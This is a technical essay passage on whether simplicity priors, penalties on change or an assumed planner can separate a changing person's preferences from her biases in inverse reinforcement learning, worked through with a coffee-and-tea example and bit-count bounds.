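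Another substitute is to lengthen the step. If an observer assumes that Nora's policy is constant within each month, thirty mornings will probably include both kinds of night, but the observer can no longer see changes within the month. Crawford and Pless's comparison with earlier work suggests that the length of the step can matter a lot. Two studies that added up American-style scanner data by month found that shoppers used 97 and 99 per cent of their spending efficiently, against 51 per cent in the daily Danish data. The two studies also covered fewer kinds of goods, but Crawford and Pless think that most of the difference comes from the Danish data having about five times as many observations per household, and that monthly totals may hide real inconsistencies. A shorter step would reveal more of these inconsistencies without showing whether they are mistakes or changes of taste.

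## What a preference for simple explanations selects

A uniform prior over planners leaves the observer's beliefs about Nora's rewards unchanged, but hardly anyone would hold such a prior. The usual replacement gives more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions. For a person who never changes, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the degenerate explanations are at most c bits longer than the simplest one. A simplicity prior might do more to rule them out for a person who does change, because the observer has to fit a degenerate explanation to Nora's behaviour afresh every day. If each fitting added 50 bits, a year's record would add 18,250 bits, and the prior would give such an explanation almost no weight.

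The hope fails because one short program can do the fitting for every day. No published paper seems to state this for changing rewards, but it follows from the 2018 definitions and standard facts about description length.

### One program for every day

Let K(π_1…π_T) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the list of Nora's daily policies given the number of days T.

To describe the explanation with the greedy planner and a copied reward R_{π_t} for each day, take the shortest program for the list of policies and add a wrapper, which is a short piece of code around it. When someone asks for the reward of action a in state s on day t, the wrapper looks up what π_t does in s and returns 1 if that is a and 0 otherwise. The day is an input to the wrapper, so the wrapper's text is no longer for ten thousand days than for ten. Adding the code for the greedy planner gives

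K(p_g, R_{π_1}, …, R_{π_T}) ≤ K(π_1…π_T) + c₁,

where c₁ depends neither on T nor on anything Nora does.

The explanation with a drifting planner and one constant reward R* needs the program for the policies, a program for R* and another short wrapper:

K(R*, p_{π_1}, …, p_{π_T}) ≤ K(π_1…π_T) + K(R*) + c₂.

If R* is the zero reward, K(R*) is only a few bits. Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that applying a fixed algorithm to an object lengthens its shortest description by at most a constant, which depends on the algorithm and not on the object. Both bounds rest on this fact.

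A short program can run each day's planner on that day's reward and write down the resulting policies, so K(π_1…π_T), the length of the shortest description of the behaviour, exceeds the length of the shortest explanation that fits by at most a constant c₀ bits. The copied rewards are therefore within c₀ + c₁ bits of the simplest explanation, however long the record is, and the drifting planner with zero reward is similarly close. Each wrapper takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language, but nobody has given values for these constants or for the c of the original paper.

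### The cost of a wrong reward

The term K(R*) appears only once in the second bound. Suppose the entries of Nora's reward run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two drinks and two kinds of night give four entries, so there are 21^4 = 194,481 possible rewards, and specifying one takes at most 17.6 bits. So the theory that Nora has always loved coffee and detested tea, and drinks tea out of shifting habit, is at most about 18 bits longer than the theory that she wants nothing, whether after ten days or ten years.

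When the observer knows the planner, evidence against a wrong reward accumulates quickly. Suppose Nora is a softmax planner with β = 1, who values one drink at 1 and the other at −1. The probability that she drinks tea on a given day is about 0.12 if she loves coffee and about 0.88 if she loves tea. Each cup of tea therefore counts against the coffee hypothesis by a factor of e², or about 2.9 bits. A week of tea adds up to about 20 bits, which is more than it takes to specify any reward on the grid. If the planner can drift, however, the observer can revise the planner after every cup and never has to revise the reward, so even a long record does not rule out a wrong constant reward.

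An explanation fitted to the record after the fact can still predict well, because the wrapper can go around any program for the behaviour, including one that captures a real pattern. If the best available program predicts that Nora will have tea tomorrow, then so do the drifting planner and the copied reward that use this program. An observer therefore can't choose between these explanations by waiting to see what Nora drinks.

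### What the behaviour itself costs

All these explanations share the term K(π_1…π_T), which can be tiny or very large. Nora has four possible policies, so specifying one takes 2 bits. If she follows the same policy all year, describing the whole year's policies takes 2 bits plus a constant.

If she changes once, the description must also contain the date and the new policy. The change could fall at any of 364 points in the year, so the date takes log2 364, or about 8.5 bits. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) uses essentially this penalty, log T for each date, to find when a ranking of competitors changed. The new policy is one of three, which adds 1.6 bits and brings the total to about 12.

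The figure of 8.5 bits assumes that the observer knows how long the record is. If the record's length has no known upper limit, the standard code for whole numbers in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* takes about log x + 2 log log x + 1 bits for the number x, which is nearly 16 bits for a date late in the year. The code can instead state each day whether anything has changed. By the accounting in *Hierarchical Partitioning Forecaster* (2023), a year with two possible drinks and one switch then takes at most 18 bits, of which up to 8.5 encode the days when nothing changed.

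At the other extreme, Nora might adopt a random policy every morning, and the list of her policies then takes 2 × 365 = 730 bits. By Shen's counting argument, fewer than 1 per cent of such lists can be shortened by more than 7 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than lists.

| Nora's year | Behaviour alone | Greedy planner and copied rewards | Drifting planner and any fixed reward on the grid |
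|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy every day | 2 bits | 2 bits | up to 20 bits |
| One change of policy | 12 bits | 12 bits | up to 30 bits |
| A random policy each day | 730 bits | 730 bits | up to 748 bits |

The table leaves out the constants. Erratic behaviour makes every explanation, including the true one, longer by the same amount. A simplicity prior compares explanations by the difference in their lengths, so watching a more erratic person does not help the observer.

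### Reversing the signs partway through

The sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found also gets worse when both the planner and the reward may change over time. The observer can then reverse both signs on some days and not on others, because (−p_t)(−R_t) = p_t(R_t) = π_t holds separately for each day. Any explanation that fits therefore gives 2^T patterns of signs that all fit. In one of them, Nora chooses what she likes until 14 July, and from then on she hates whatever she drinks and always picks the worse option.

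To describe a single reversal, one has to add its date to the original explanation, at a cost of about log2 T bits plus a constant c₃. For a year's record this gives each possible date about 1/364 of the original explanation's weight, reduced by a further factor of 2^(−c₃). That looks like a good reason to ignore reversals. But there are 364 possible dates, and their weights add up to

(T − 1) × 2^(−log2(T − 1) − c₃) = 2^(−c₃).

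The family of single reversals has a constant total prior weight, relative to the explanation it started from, however long the record is. In a ten-year record, each date has about a tenth of the weight it had in a one-year record, but there are about ten times as many dates. The total is also constant for the family of all 2^T patterns. A program can read T further bits as a list of signs, so each pattern adds T bits plus a constant to the program's length. Each pattern's weight is therefore proportional to 2^-T, and the weights of all 2^T patterns add up to a constant.

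Armstrong wrote that ruling out any specific reward takes at most one bit of information. If a person never changes, one trustworthy fact, such as that Nora enjoyed her tea on the first morning, is enough for the observer to determine which of two opposite rewards is hers. If signs can reverse over time, that fact settles the sign only for the first morning. The observer then needs such a fact for every day, or must assume that people do not suddenly begin to choose what they hate. Almost everyone would rightly make that assumption, but it is a normative assumption about how planners change. If the planner has to stay the same throughout, the sign cannot reverse partway through, and the only possible reversal is of the whole record.

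### Charging for changes

The natural fix is to penalise change directly. The observer adds λ_R to an explanation's penalty for every day the reward changes, and λ_P for every day the planner changes. It then looks for the explanation with the lowest total penalty that fits, which favours stable explanations.

Suppose Nora's policy changes k times. On each of those days her reward or her planner must have changed, because the same planner with the same reward returns the same policy. The total penalty is therefore at least k · min(λ_R, λ_P), and the degenerate explanations reach this minimum. If λ_R is smaller, the greedy planner with copied rewards has a total penalty of k · λ_R, since a copied reward changes only when the policy does. If λ_P is smaller, a fixed reward with a drifting planner has a total penalty of k · λ_P. Whenever λ_R and λ_P differ, every explanation with the minimum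 total penalty attributes all k changes to whichever of the reward and planner has the smaller penalty. If they are equal, each change can be attributed to either one, so there are 2^k ways to divide the changes with the same total penalty.

The record affects the result only through the number of changes, k, which is the same for both explanations, so the ratio between the penalties determines whether the observer attributes the changes to Nora's tastes or her habits. With twelve changes, λ_R = 5 and λ_P = 8, the total penalty is 60 for changes of taste and 96 for changes of habit, so the observer concludes that Nora's tastes changed twelve times. Swapping the two penalties reverses the conclusion. If we read the penalties as bits, they amount to a prior on which a change of taste is 2^3 = 8 times as likely as a change of habit. An observer who weighs all the ways of dividing the changes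 between tastes and habits, using only the penalties, will attribute each change to taste with a probability of about 8 in 9, however many changes there are.

Even then the observer does not know what Nora wants. If planner changes are penalized less than reward changes, every constant reward receives the same penalty, since only changes are counted. An example of Armstrong's shows both problems. An agent keeps pressing one of two buttons, and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a control button. Perhaps the agent wants the left button pressed, and the control button overrides its wishes half of the time, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants the right button pressed, and the control button releases it from a constraint. Or the control button may change which button the agent enjoys pressing. A low penalty on reward changes selects the third explanation. A low penalty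 on planner changes leaves a tie between the first two, which give the agent different wishes.

One could instead penalise the size of each change in reward, so that a gradual shift in taste gets a small penalty and a sudden conversion gets a large one. This does not work with the greedy planner, which only compares rewards. If we multiply all of Nora's copied rewards by 0.001, every change in them becomes a thousand times smaller and the planner still picks the same drinks. The observer can therefore explain every change in behaviour as a change in taste and make the total penalty as small as they like. To prevent this, the size of the rewards must affect behaviour. It does under a softmax planner with a known β, because smaller rewards make its choices more random, but then the observer has assumed the planner.

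Published methods rule out a change in either the reward or the planner. Shehab and colleagues assume a known planner and look for the fewest switches in reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks a reward that jumps at unknown times, and assumes that the observed agents always learn by following the gradient of their reward. Neither allows the planner to change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) instead estimates one fixed reward for an agent whose policy is still improving. In Han and Lee's model, each competitor has a score, and the probability that i beats j is exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)), which is the softmax formula for two options. They applied it to professional basketball, where it makes sense to attribute a change in results to a change in how good the teams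 are. Applied to Nora's drinks, the same method could find the date her choices changed, but it would always attribute the change to how much she values tea and coffee.

These choices can be reasonable when we independently know something about the agent. For example, an engineer who wrote a robot's learning algorithm knows why the robot's behaviour is changing. For a person, we might try to set the penalties by studying how often other people's tastes and habits change, but we would first have to divide those people's behaviour into tastes and habits.

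### Counting running time

Description length takes no account of how long a program runs, which seems a poor way to judge theories about minds that have to make up their minds by breakfast. It is also uncomputable, because some programs never halt and no algorithm can identify all of them. Leonid Levin's measure addresses both complaints by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

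Kt(x) = min (length of program + log2 of its running time),

where the minimum is over all programs that output x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this measure to planner-reward pairs by counting the time it takes to run the planner on the reward. Running the planner computes the behaviour, so no explanation can have a Kt much lower than the behaviour's own. The drifting planner with zero reward comes close to this minimum, as the indifferent planner does for a fixed person.

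With two drinks, the greedy planner with copied rewards takes about twice as long to run. This adds only one bit to the total, even over a year, because the running time of the whole year doubles only once. With |A| actions, the increase is about log2 |A| bits, whatever the horizon.

The appendix to the 2018 paper also includes a harsher measure that adds the running time instead of its logarithm. Under that measure, the waste does grow each day. The greedy planner then needs Armstrong and Mindermann's trick of recognising a copied reward from its source code, while the drifting planner needs no trick under either measure.

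Penalizing slow programs can count against a sensible explanation. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) study priors that give less weight to slow programs. They prove that as the record gets longer, a program's share of the weight shrinks to nothing if its running time grows faster than that of another program that produces the same record. If Nora really does reread her whole diary every morning before choosing a drink, she reads 1 + 2 + … + 365 = 66,795 entries in a year. A program that could produce the same choices with one step a day would be 183 times as fast, which gives it an advantage of 7.5 bits after one year and nearly 11 bits after ten. The prior therefore increasingly favors a shortcut that leaves out her deliberation over the true account of how she decides.

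Such priors can still predict well. Filan and colleagues show that if a reasonably fast program can generate a sequence, the number of errors made by a predictor based on their prior grows only as the logarithm of the sequence's length. Such a predictor might be very good at guessing Nora's next drink, but it would have no better basis than before for dividing her behaviour into wants and habits.

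A stronger penalty on time leads to a different failure. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out, in a discussion of AI training, that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table that memorises everything. A table of Nora's drinks by date is the simplest way to build either a drifting planner or a set of copied rewards. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) finds that the original speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is the most conservative of three priors, in that the best compression found so far is practically final under it. An observer who relied on it would have little reason to keep looking for a deeper account of Nora once a serviceable table was available.

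### Restrictions on the reward or the planner

Other fixes measure the simplicity of only the reward or only the planner. These already led to empty explanations for a person who doesn't change. For a person who does, they also predetermine how a change in behaviour is explained. If only the reward has to be simple, the observer can keep it at zero and attribute every change in behaviour to habit. If only the planner has to be simple, the observer can copy the behaviour into the rewards and attribute every change to taste.

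Some people have proposed that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann think most such proposals come from a wish to get around their result rather than from a principled view of planners and rewards. For a person who doesn't change over time, a mixture of degenerate explanations already meets the requirement. Mixing is even easier when the person can change, because the observer can use copied rewards on odd dates and a drifting planner on even ones. Nora then gets exactly what she wants on odd dates and wants nothing on even ones. If her behaviour has no pattern, each component contains half of it, and the whole explanation is hardly longer than before.

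A more drastic construction works for any behaviour and nearly any fixed reward. It splits the shortest program for Nora's policies in half, puts one half in the planner, and writes the other into the digits of the reward, starting from the fourth decimal place. The planner reads those digits, joins the two halves and runs the program. The planner and the reward then carry equal amounts of information about her behaviour, and the observer can still choose the first three decimal places of the reward freely. This is not a plausible account of a person, but it satisfies the requirement and adds almost no complexity.

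A reader of Armstrong's informal version had a more promising idea: require a simple reward and a planner that is effective at obtaining it. This excludes the zero reward, which no planner can pursue, and the double negative, whose planner obtains as little reward as possible. It does not exclude the copied reward, because the greedy planner obtains all of it, and when behaviour is simple the copied reward is simple too. If Nora keeps one policy all year, her copied reward takes 2 bits. The reader also noticed that the rule tends to select things people pursue for the sake of something else. In any case, requiring that people be good at getting what they want is a normative assumption. Someone replying to a similar proposal asked what would follow if people's actions were making the future worse in ways they did not understand. A system that assumed they were effective might conclude that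 they wanted the worse future.

### Failing to exclude and actually preferring

The derivations above prove that simplicity does not exclude the degenerate explanations of a changing person, but not the stronger claim that a simplicity prior favours them over a sensible one. Armstrong often makes that stronger claim. In a 2020 talk, for instance, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be that people are fully rational, fully anti-rational or indifferent to everything. The claim depends on Conjecture 9, and critics reply that the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour.

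*Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives the main argument for the stronger claim, which is that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy does. Change over time strengthens this argument, because a sensible account of Nora has to classify each change in her behaviour as a change of taste or a change of habit. If no rule connects these classifications with one another or with her behaviour, k changes require k bits that her behaviour does not contain. With forty changes, these bits alone would make the degenerate explanations outweigh the sensible one by a factor of about a trillion, and each further change would double that factor.

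However, a short rule might supply the verdicts. Perhaps Nora's habits change only when she moves house, and all her other changes are changes of taste. The classification then takes a fixed number of bits however often she changes, and the sensible explanation may stay close in length to the degenerate ones or even be shorter. How regular such verdicts are in real people is partly an empirical question, but no one can answer it from behaviour alone, because behaviour does not show which changes are of habit and which are of taste. A sensible explanation can be shorter than the copies by at most a fixed number of bits, whereas without such a rule the copies' advantage grows with every change.

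## Whether the true explanation could still be the simplest

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the sensible account of a person may itself be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. He accepts that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but argues that each includes the person's policy, and that the shortest way to include a policy is to use the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose this program runs Nora's real planner on her real reward. The indifferent planner then consists of her real planner, her real reward and an instruction to ignore any other reward it receives, so it is slightly longer than the true pair, as are the other degenerate pairs. An observer who went through explanations in order of length would reach the true one first.

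Kokotajlo calls this possibility the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. It contradicts Conjecture 9 but is compatible with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. He suspects simplicity is insufficient, but thinks the 2018 paper gives little reason to believe so.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo argues that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, with L(C) = E. This history also has degenerate explanations. In one, the universe began as an empty void and the only law is that E then happens. In another, the initial conditions already contained all of E and the laws do nothing. Both explanations are only slightly longer than the shortest description of E. Kokotajlo also finds counterparts in physics for the arguments behind Conjecture 9. If simplicity cannot identify a person's preferences for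 those reasons, it cannot identify the laws of nature either, and he expects few philosophers of science to accept that conclusion on these grounds.

One participant in the discussion replied that prediction needs no decomposition in either field. An observer can predict Nora's next drink without separating her wants from her habits, and the void theory predicts eclipses as well as any other. The decomposition matters for counterfactual questions, such as Kokotajlo's example of whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if the launch codes had been on the internet. Answering such a question requires changing the initial conditions and applying the same laws. Under the void theory, E happens whatever the initial conditions are, which implies that publishing the codes would have been harmless. The participant agreed that a search for simple and accurate theories might end with laws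 that are useless for such questions, but thought physics more likely to avoid the problem because the world may run on simple laws that work the same way from any starting state. They would be astonished to find that people have a reward in their heads that drives their behaviour.

Another participant noticed that the history of the universe shows the same laws acting on many different states, while an observer of Nora sees one output of her planner and never sees its input. If Nora's planner stays the same while her reward changes, her policies on ten days give the observer ten outputs of that planner, but still none of the inputs. The observer is like a physicist who has timed ten falling balls without knowing how far any of them fell. Nearly any law of falling fits those times if the physicist can choose the heights afterwards.

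### The arguments for Conjecture 9

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person must be very complex, because it has to state the size of every bias in every situation. Kokotajlo replies that this is at best half an argument. Behaviour comes from a huge, messy neural network in a varied environment, so even the shortest way to generate it must be complex. The argument still has to show that the sensible account is longer than that. Complexity alone is not a reason to reject an explanation, since even the laws of physics probably take at least a page of code.

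They also argue that the sensible account contains information that the policy lacks, since it treats some choices as mistakes. Kokotajlo agrees, but says this is true of every way of generating anything. The phrase "a thousand nines" contains information that the number lacks, such as how to spell "nines", yet it is shorter than the thousand digits. Armstrong answers by comparing two compressed files, one that unpacks into Nora's policy and another that unpacks into the same policy plus a large table of her biases. If the table is at least partly independent of the policy, the second file must be larger.

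Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute. A standard fact about description length makes the disagreement precise. Let b be the table of biases and π* the shortest program for the policy π. Then, up to small terms,

K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π*),

where K(b | π*) is the number of further bits needed to produce the table by someone who already has π*. The true pair generates both the policy and the table, so it is at least about this long. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, K(b | π*) is close to zero, because π* already consists of Nora's planner and reward. Armstrong expects it to be large. He conceded that there might be a simple route from the policy to the biases, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it.

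This failure is also the paper's remaining argument for the conjecture. Kokotajlo points out that physicists have not finished their search either, and that they do not work by listing theories in order of length. Another reason to give the failure little weight is that nobody has ever had the shortest program for a person's behaviour, so nobody has tried to infer the person's biases from it.

Kokotajlo gives one case in which choosing the simplest explanation may identify the right preference. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. Perhaps they want the poor to be better off but have a long list of quirks that get in the way. Or perhaps they want their friends, and themselves, to believe that they care. The second explanation is much simpler, and many of us would accept it for that reason. But in comparing the two, we have already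 assumed that people mostly do what serves their wants. Without that assumption, the person may want nothing and donate out of routine, and we can't rule this out by favoring simplicity.

Kokotajlo instead expects the simplest generator of human behaviour to have many components that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI system should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

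### Near copies and reversed signs

Armstrong's point that excluding the three degenerate pairs leaves near copies of them holds even if the true pair is the shortest. He thinks the exclusion takes only two bits of information. Kokotajlo thinks a search in order of length would not settle on these near copies. One can add a needless complication to any theory, but the result is longer than the original, so the search reaches it later.

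That answer works for changes that make a theory longer, but reversing the signs doesn't always make it longer. Swapping "highest" for "lowest" in a greedy planner and plus for minus in the reward can leave the length the same, so neither version has to be simpler than the other.

Kokotajlo took the tie as a sign that the argument must be wrong, since theories in any field have counterparts in which two inversions cancel out. He is right that physics has such pairs. The electric force between two particles depends on the product of their charges, so calling electrons positive and protons negative would not change any prediction. Physicists therefore set the sign by convention, but setting the sign of Nora's reward that way would determine which drink an AI system brings her.

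### When a drifting reward is the shortest explanation

Now suppose the hypothesis is true of Nora, whose tastes change. Her tiredness each morning runs from 1 to 50. Tea is always worth 0 to her, and coffee is worth (tiredness − m)/50 after m months. Her planner never changes. It picks the drink with the higher value, or tea if the values are equal. At first she drinks coffee every morning. After ten months she drinks it only when her tiredness is above 10, and after fifty months she never does. Listing the date on which each level of tiredness switched from coffee to tea would take about 530 bits. One short formula for the drift generates all fifty dates, so the drift could well be part of the shortest program.

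The degenerate explanations can use the same formula. The copied reward gives 1 to coffee and 0 to tea when tiredness is above m, and the reverse otherwise. A drifting planner can apply the same rule even if Nora detests coffee throughout. As shown earlier for any behaviour, explanations with copied rewards are at most c₀ + c₁ bits longer than the shortest explanation, however long the record is.

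Bayes' rule turns this gap into odds. The true explanation and the copy both give the observed policies a probability of 1, so only their prior weights count:

P(true | record) / P(copy | record) = 2^(K(copy) − K(true)) ≤ 2^(c₀ + c₁).

If the bound is 10 bits, the odds in favour of the true explanation never exceed 1,024 to 1, whether the record covers one year or fifty.

In ordinary model selection, the odds in favour of the true model keep growing as data accumulate. Suppose Nora has tea on a random 70 per cent of mornings, and a rival model puts the figure at 50 per cent. Each morning favours the true model by about 0.12 bits on average, which adds up to about 12 bits after a hundred mornings and 119 after a thousand, enough to outweigh any plausible difference in simplicity. A poor choice of programming language shifts the comparison by a fixed number of bits, so enough data will outweigh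 that too. But the whole difference between the true explanation and its copies is a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language can permanently decide which one is favoured.

A fixed advantage may still be large, and the observer may be right to rely on it. But this confidence would come from how the observer measures simplicity, and if it were misplaced, no amount of watching Nora would correct it.

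### Identical predictions

The odds stop growing because the explanations never disagree about what Nora will do. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a rival to general relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. When two theories agree on the data so far but may disagree later, physicists can prefer the simpler one and test that choice against new data. They can never test the choice between general relativity and the angel theory this way. This does no harm in physics, because both theories work equally well for calculating orbits.

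One reader of the essay noted as an exception that an agent who cared about angels might act differently depending on whether it believed in them. An AI system that is supposed to serve Nora is always in a similar position, because what it should do depends on which of several rewards is hers. Fifty months into her record, a system that accepts the drifting reward would bring her tea, while one that accepts the reversed signs would bring her coffee, even though both predict that she would choose tea for herself.

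Another reader gave the harsher example of heroin. People who try it would then behave as if they wanted it, so an AI system might infer that people wanted heroin all along and that not trying it is a mistake.

### What could count as evidence

The degenerate explanations can also account for what people say about their preferences, although another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument thought that such remarks rule them out. The participant's examples were people saying that they would be exercising if they were more rational, or that they have gone off coffee. Speech is behaviour too, so if Nora says that she no longer likes coffee, the copied reward gives 1 to saying so.

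*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a few labelled examples might help. For instance, if people told a learning system that a certain case of anchoring is a bias, the system might then be able to use psychology papers and fiction as information about preferences, instead of only as things people have written. The labels are normative assumptions, and Armstrong is unsure whether a few would be enough. People also can't simply supply them by judging themselves, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with the order of the questions.

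In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both, any differences must come from bias. But preferences can change over time. If Nora drinks coffee on Monday and disapproves of it on Tuesday, the observer can attribute the difference to bias only by assuming that her tastes stayed the same overnight.

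The mechanism that produces the behaviour would be more direct evidence. The appendix to the 2018 paper gives two short programs for Alice, the poker player who may want either Bob's money or Bob himself. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in the hand described earlier. Knowing which one she runs would show what she wants, provided that the variable named as her chance of winning does represent that chance. If it represented her chance of losing, the first program would belong to an Alice who wants to lose. One could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob holds, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret each other in this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

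In a companion essay with the same main title, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong calls knowledge of an agent's complete policy *black-box* knowledge. Steven Byrnes asked him whether going further, to a perfect model of a brain, would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not unless one also had a function that turned a snapshot of the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

If neuroscientists could track Nora's brain over the fifty months and found one quantity that fell steadily while the procedure using it stayed the same, that would support a stable planner with a drifting reward. Her drinks alone could not provide that support. The neuroscientists would still have to show that the quantity represents how much she wants coffee rather than, say, how strong her habit is. If they instead found changes scattered across parts of the brain that serve both wants and biases, a short program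 that separates the two would seem less likely. Armstrong gives some reasons to expect such mixing: the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste, and the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust.

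## Assuming the planner is known and rewards change rarely

An observer can assume that Nora plans in a particular way and then infer how her rewards change. The usual choice is a softmax planner with a known β. Any change in her behaviour must then come from a change in her rewards or from the approach of some future event, not from a change in her planner. Most published work on rewards that change over time starts from this assumption. It rules out far more explanations than a preference for simplicity does, but it doesn't fully determine her rewards, and it leads to wrong inferences if β changes.

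### What stays free when the planner is known

Let ν_t(s) be the value to the agent of being in state s on day t, including everything that may follow. A softmax planner with β = 1 chooses action a with probability

π_t(a|s) = exp(R_t(s,a) + γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)] − ν_t(s)).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much tomorrow counts relative to today, and E averages over the states s′ that may come next. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

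R_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s).

Cao and colleagues proved that, for any ν that is zero after the last step, the formula gives a reward that produces the observed policy exactly, and that no other rewards produce it. Shehab and colleagues build their methods on this result. Setting ν to zero everywhere gives R_t = log π_t, the copied reward for a softmax planner described earlier.

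Suppose Nora drinks coffee after 73 per cent of her bad nights. Under this planner, coffee must be worth 1 more to her than tea in total, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. We can choose ν freely, and different choices explain this total differently. Under one, she enjoys coffee by 1 more than tea and doesn't mind sleeping badly. Under another, she enjoys coffee by 2 more, but it makes another bad night 50 percentage points more likely, and a bad night is worth 2 less to her than a good one. Without discounting, the total is again 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

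Shehab and colleagues test their methods on a square grid of 25 cells, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, for 50 steps. The reward therefore has 25 cells × 5 actions × 50 steps = 6,250 values. The policy provides 5,000 independent probabilities, four per cell and step, because the five must add up to 1. The other 1,250 numbers are the values of ν, which the observer can choose freely. Watching more runs does not reduce this number, because every reward function that fits the policy predicts the same choices. If the planner were unknown, all 6,250 values would be free.

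Observing the agent in a second environment works as a remedy only if the agent has the same reward in both. If Nora's reward may change every day, she would have to live the same day once in each environment, which is impossible.

### Why a constant reward is much easier to find

If the observer assumes that the reward never changes, they have to infer only 125 values from the same 5,000 probabilities. Most policies then fit no constant reward, so the observer can use behaviour to refute the assumption, provided the planner is right.

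The extra information comes from how behaviour changes as the end approaches. On the last step there is no future to consider, so the agent's choices depend only on what each action is worth now. Suppose that on the last morning, after a bad night, Nora drinks coffee with probability 0.88, which corresponds to a difference in value of 2 in coffee's favour. On the morning before, with another night still to come, the probability is 0.73, a difference of 1. If her reward is constant, coffee must lower the value of her future by 1 by making the next night worse. If her reward can change, she may instead have liked coffee less on the earlier morning.

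Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward that doesn't change, up to an added constant, if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and its possible courses of action divide its time among the states in enough different ways. When moves never fail, it is enough that the agent can stay where it starts and that the horizon exceeds the distance to the farthest state. On the 5×5 grid, the cell farthest from a corner is 8 moves away, so a horizon of 9 steps is enough for an observer who knows the exact policy.

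The observer must also know what the agent expects after the last step. A robot whose task ends there expects nothing more, but Nora's life goes on after the observer stops watching, and the record does not contain what she expects from the rest of it.

### Finding the fewest switches

Many real cases probably lie between a reward that never changes and one that changes at every step. For these, Shehab and colleagues have an algorithm that finds a reward history with the fewest possible switches. Because their agent plans ahead, the algorithm works backwards from the end:

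1. Take the steps from some point to the end and check whether one constant reward fits them all. This means solving a set of linear equations.
2. Find the earliest starting point for which a constant reward still fits. The algorithm tries the midpoint of the remaining range and moves earlier if it finds a solution and later if it doesn't. With 50 steps this takes about six tries.
3. Record a switch at that point, keep the reward, and calculate the value of each state there.
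4. Treat those values as the future, and repeat the search on the steps before the switch until the first step is reached.

Behaviour can change without a switch of reward. For example, a constant reward explains Nora's move from 0.73 to 0.88.

Making each interval as long as possible gives the fewest switches. If one reward fits an interval, it also fits any part of that interval. Counting back from the end, another history therefore can't have its first switch earlier than the algorithm's first, or its second earlier than the algorithm's second, and so on, so it can't reach the beginning with fewer switches. The proof also requires that the reward chosen for a later interval never makes an earlier interval harder to fit. The published argument for this step adjusts the reward only at the end of the interval, which would stop it from being constant. The claim is still true, because adding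 the same potential shaping at every step of the interval keeps the reward constant and makes up for any difference in the future values.

As shown earlier, an observer cannot use a penalty on changes to determine whether tastes or habits changed. Here, assuming the planner settles that question, and the observer needs the penalty only to determine when the changes happened.

### Eight million trajectories and one life

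Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on an artificial agent with ten random rewards, each of which switched five times in 50 steps. When the algorithm received the exact policy, it found all five switches every time. They then gave it a policy estimated from recorded trajectories. The last column shows how well the intervals between the switches it found match the true intervals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

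| Trajectories | Switches found, on average | Match with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The algorithm needs so much data because it works with a separate set of probabilities for every cell at every step. It allows each estimated probability a margin of error of

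√(ln(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of visits to that cell at that step, and δ is the confidence level, here 0.9999. If 200,000 trajectories spread evenly over the 25 cells, each cell gets 8,000 visits per step and the margin is 0.025. With 8,000,000 trajectories it is 0.004. Wider margins let a constant reward fit for longer, so the algorithm errs in one direction only. It never found more switches than there were.

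Nora supplies one trajectory, so on any given day n is 1 for the state she was in and 0 for every other state. For n = 1 the formula gives a margin of 2.2, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, her choice rules out nothing. A constant reward therefore fits any record of her life, and no reward switches are ever needed to explain her behavior.

Stronger assumptions about the reward reduce the amount of data needed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix β and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer knows. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, so a hundred times as many trajectories make the error about ten times smaller. But these trajectories are separate runs by an agent whose weights stay the same, and a person does not produce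 such runs.

### Rewards built from a few maps

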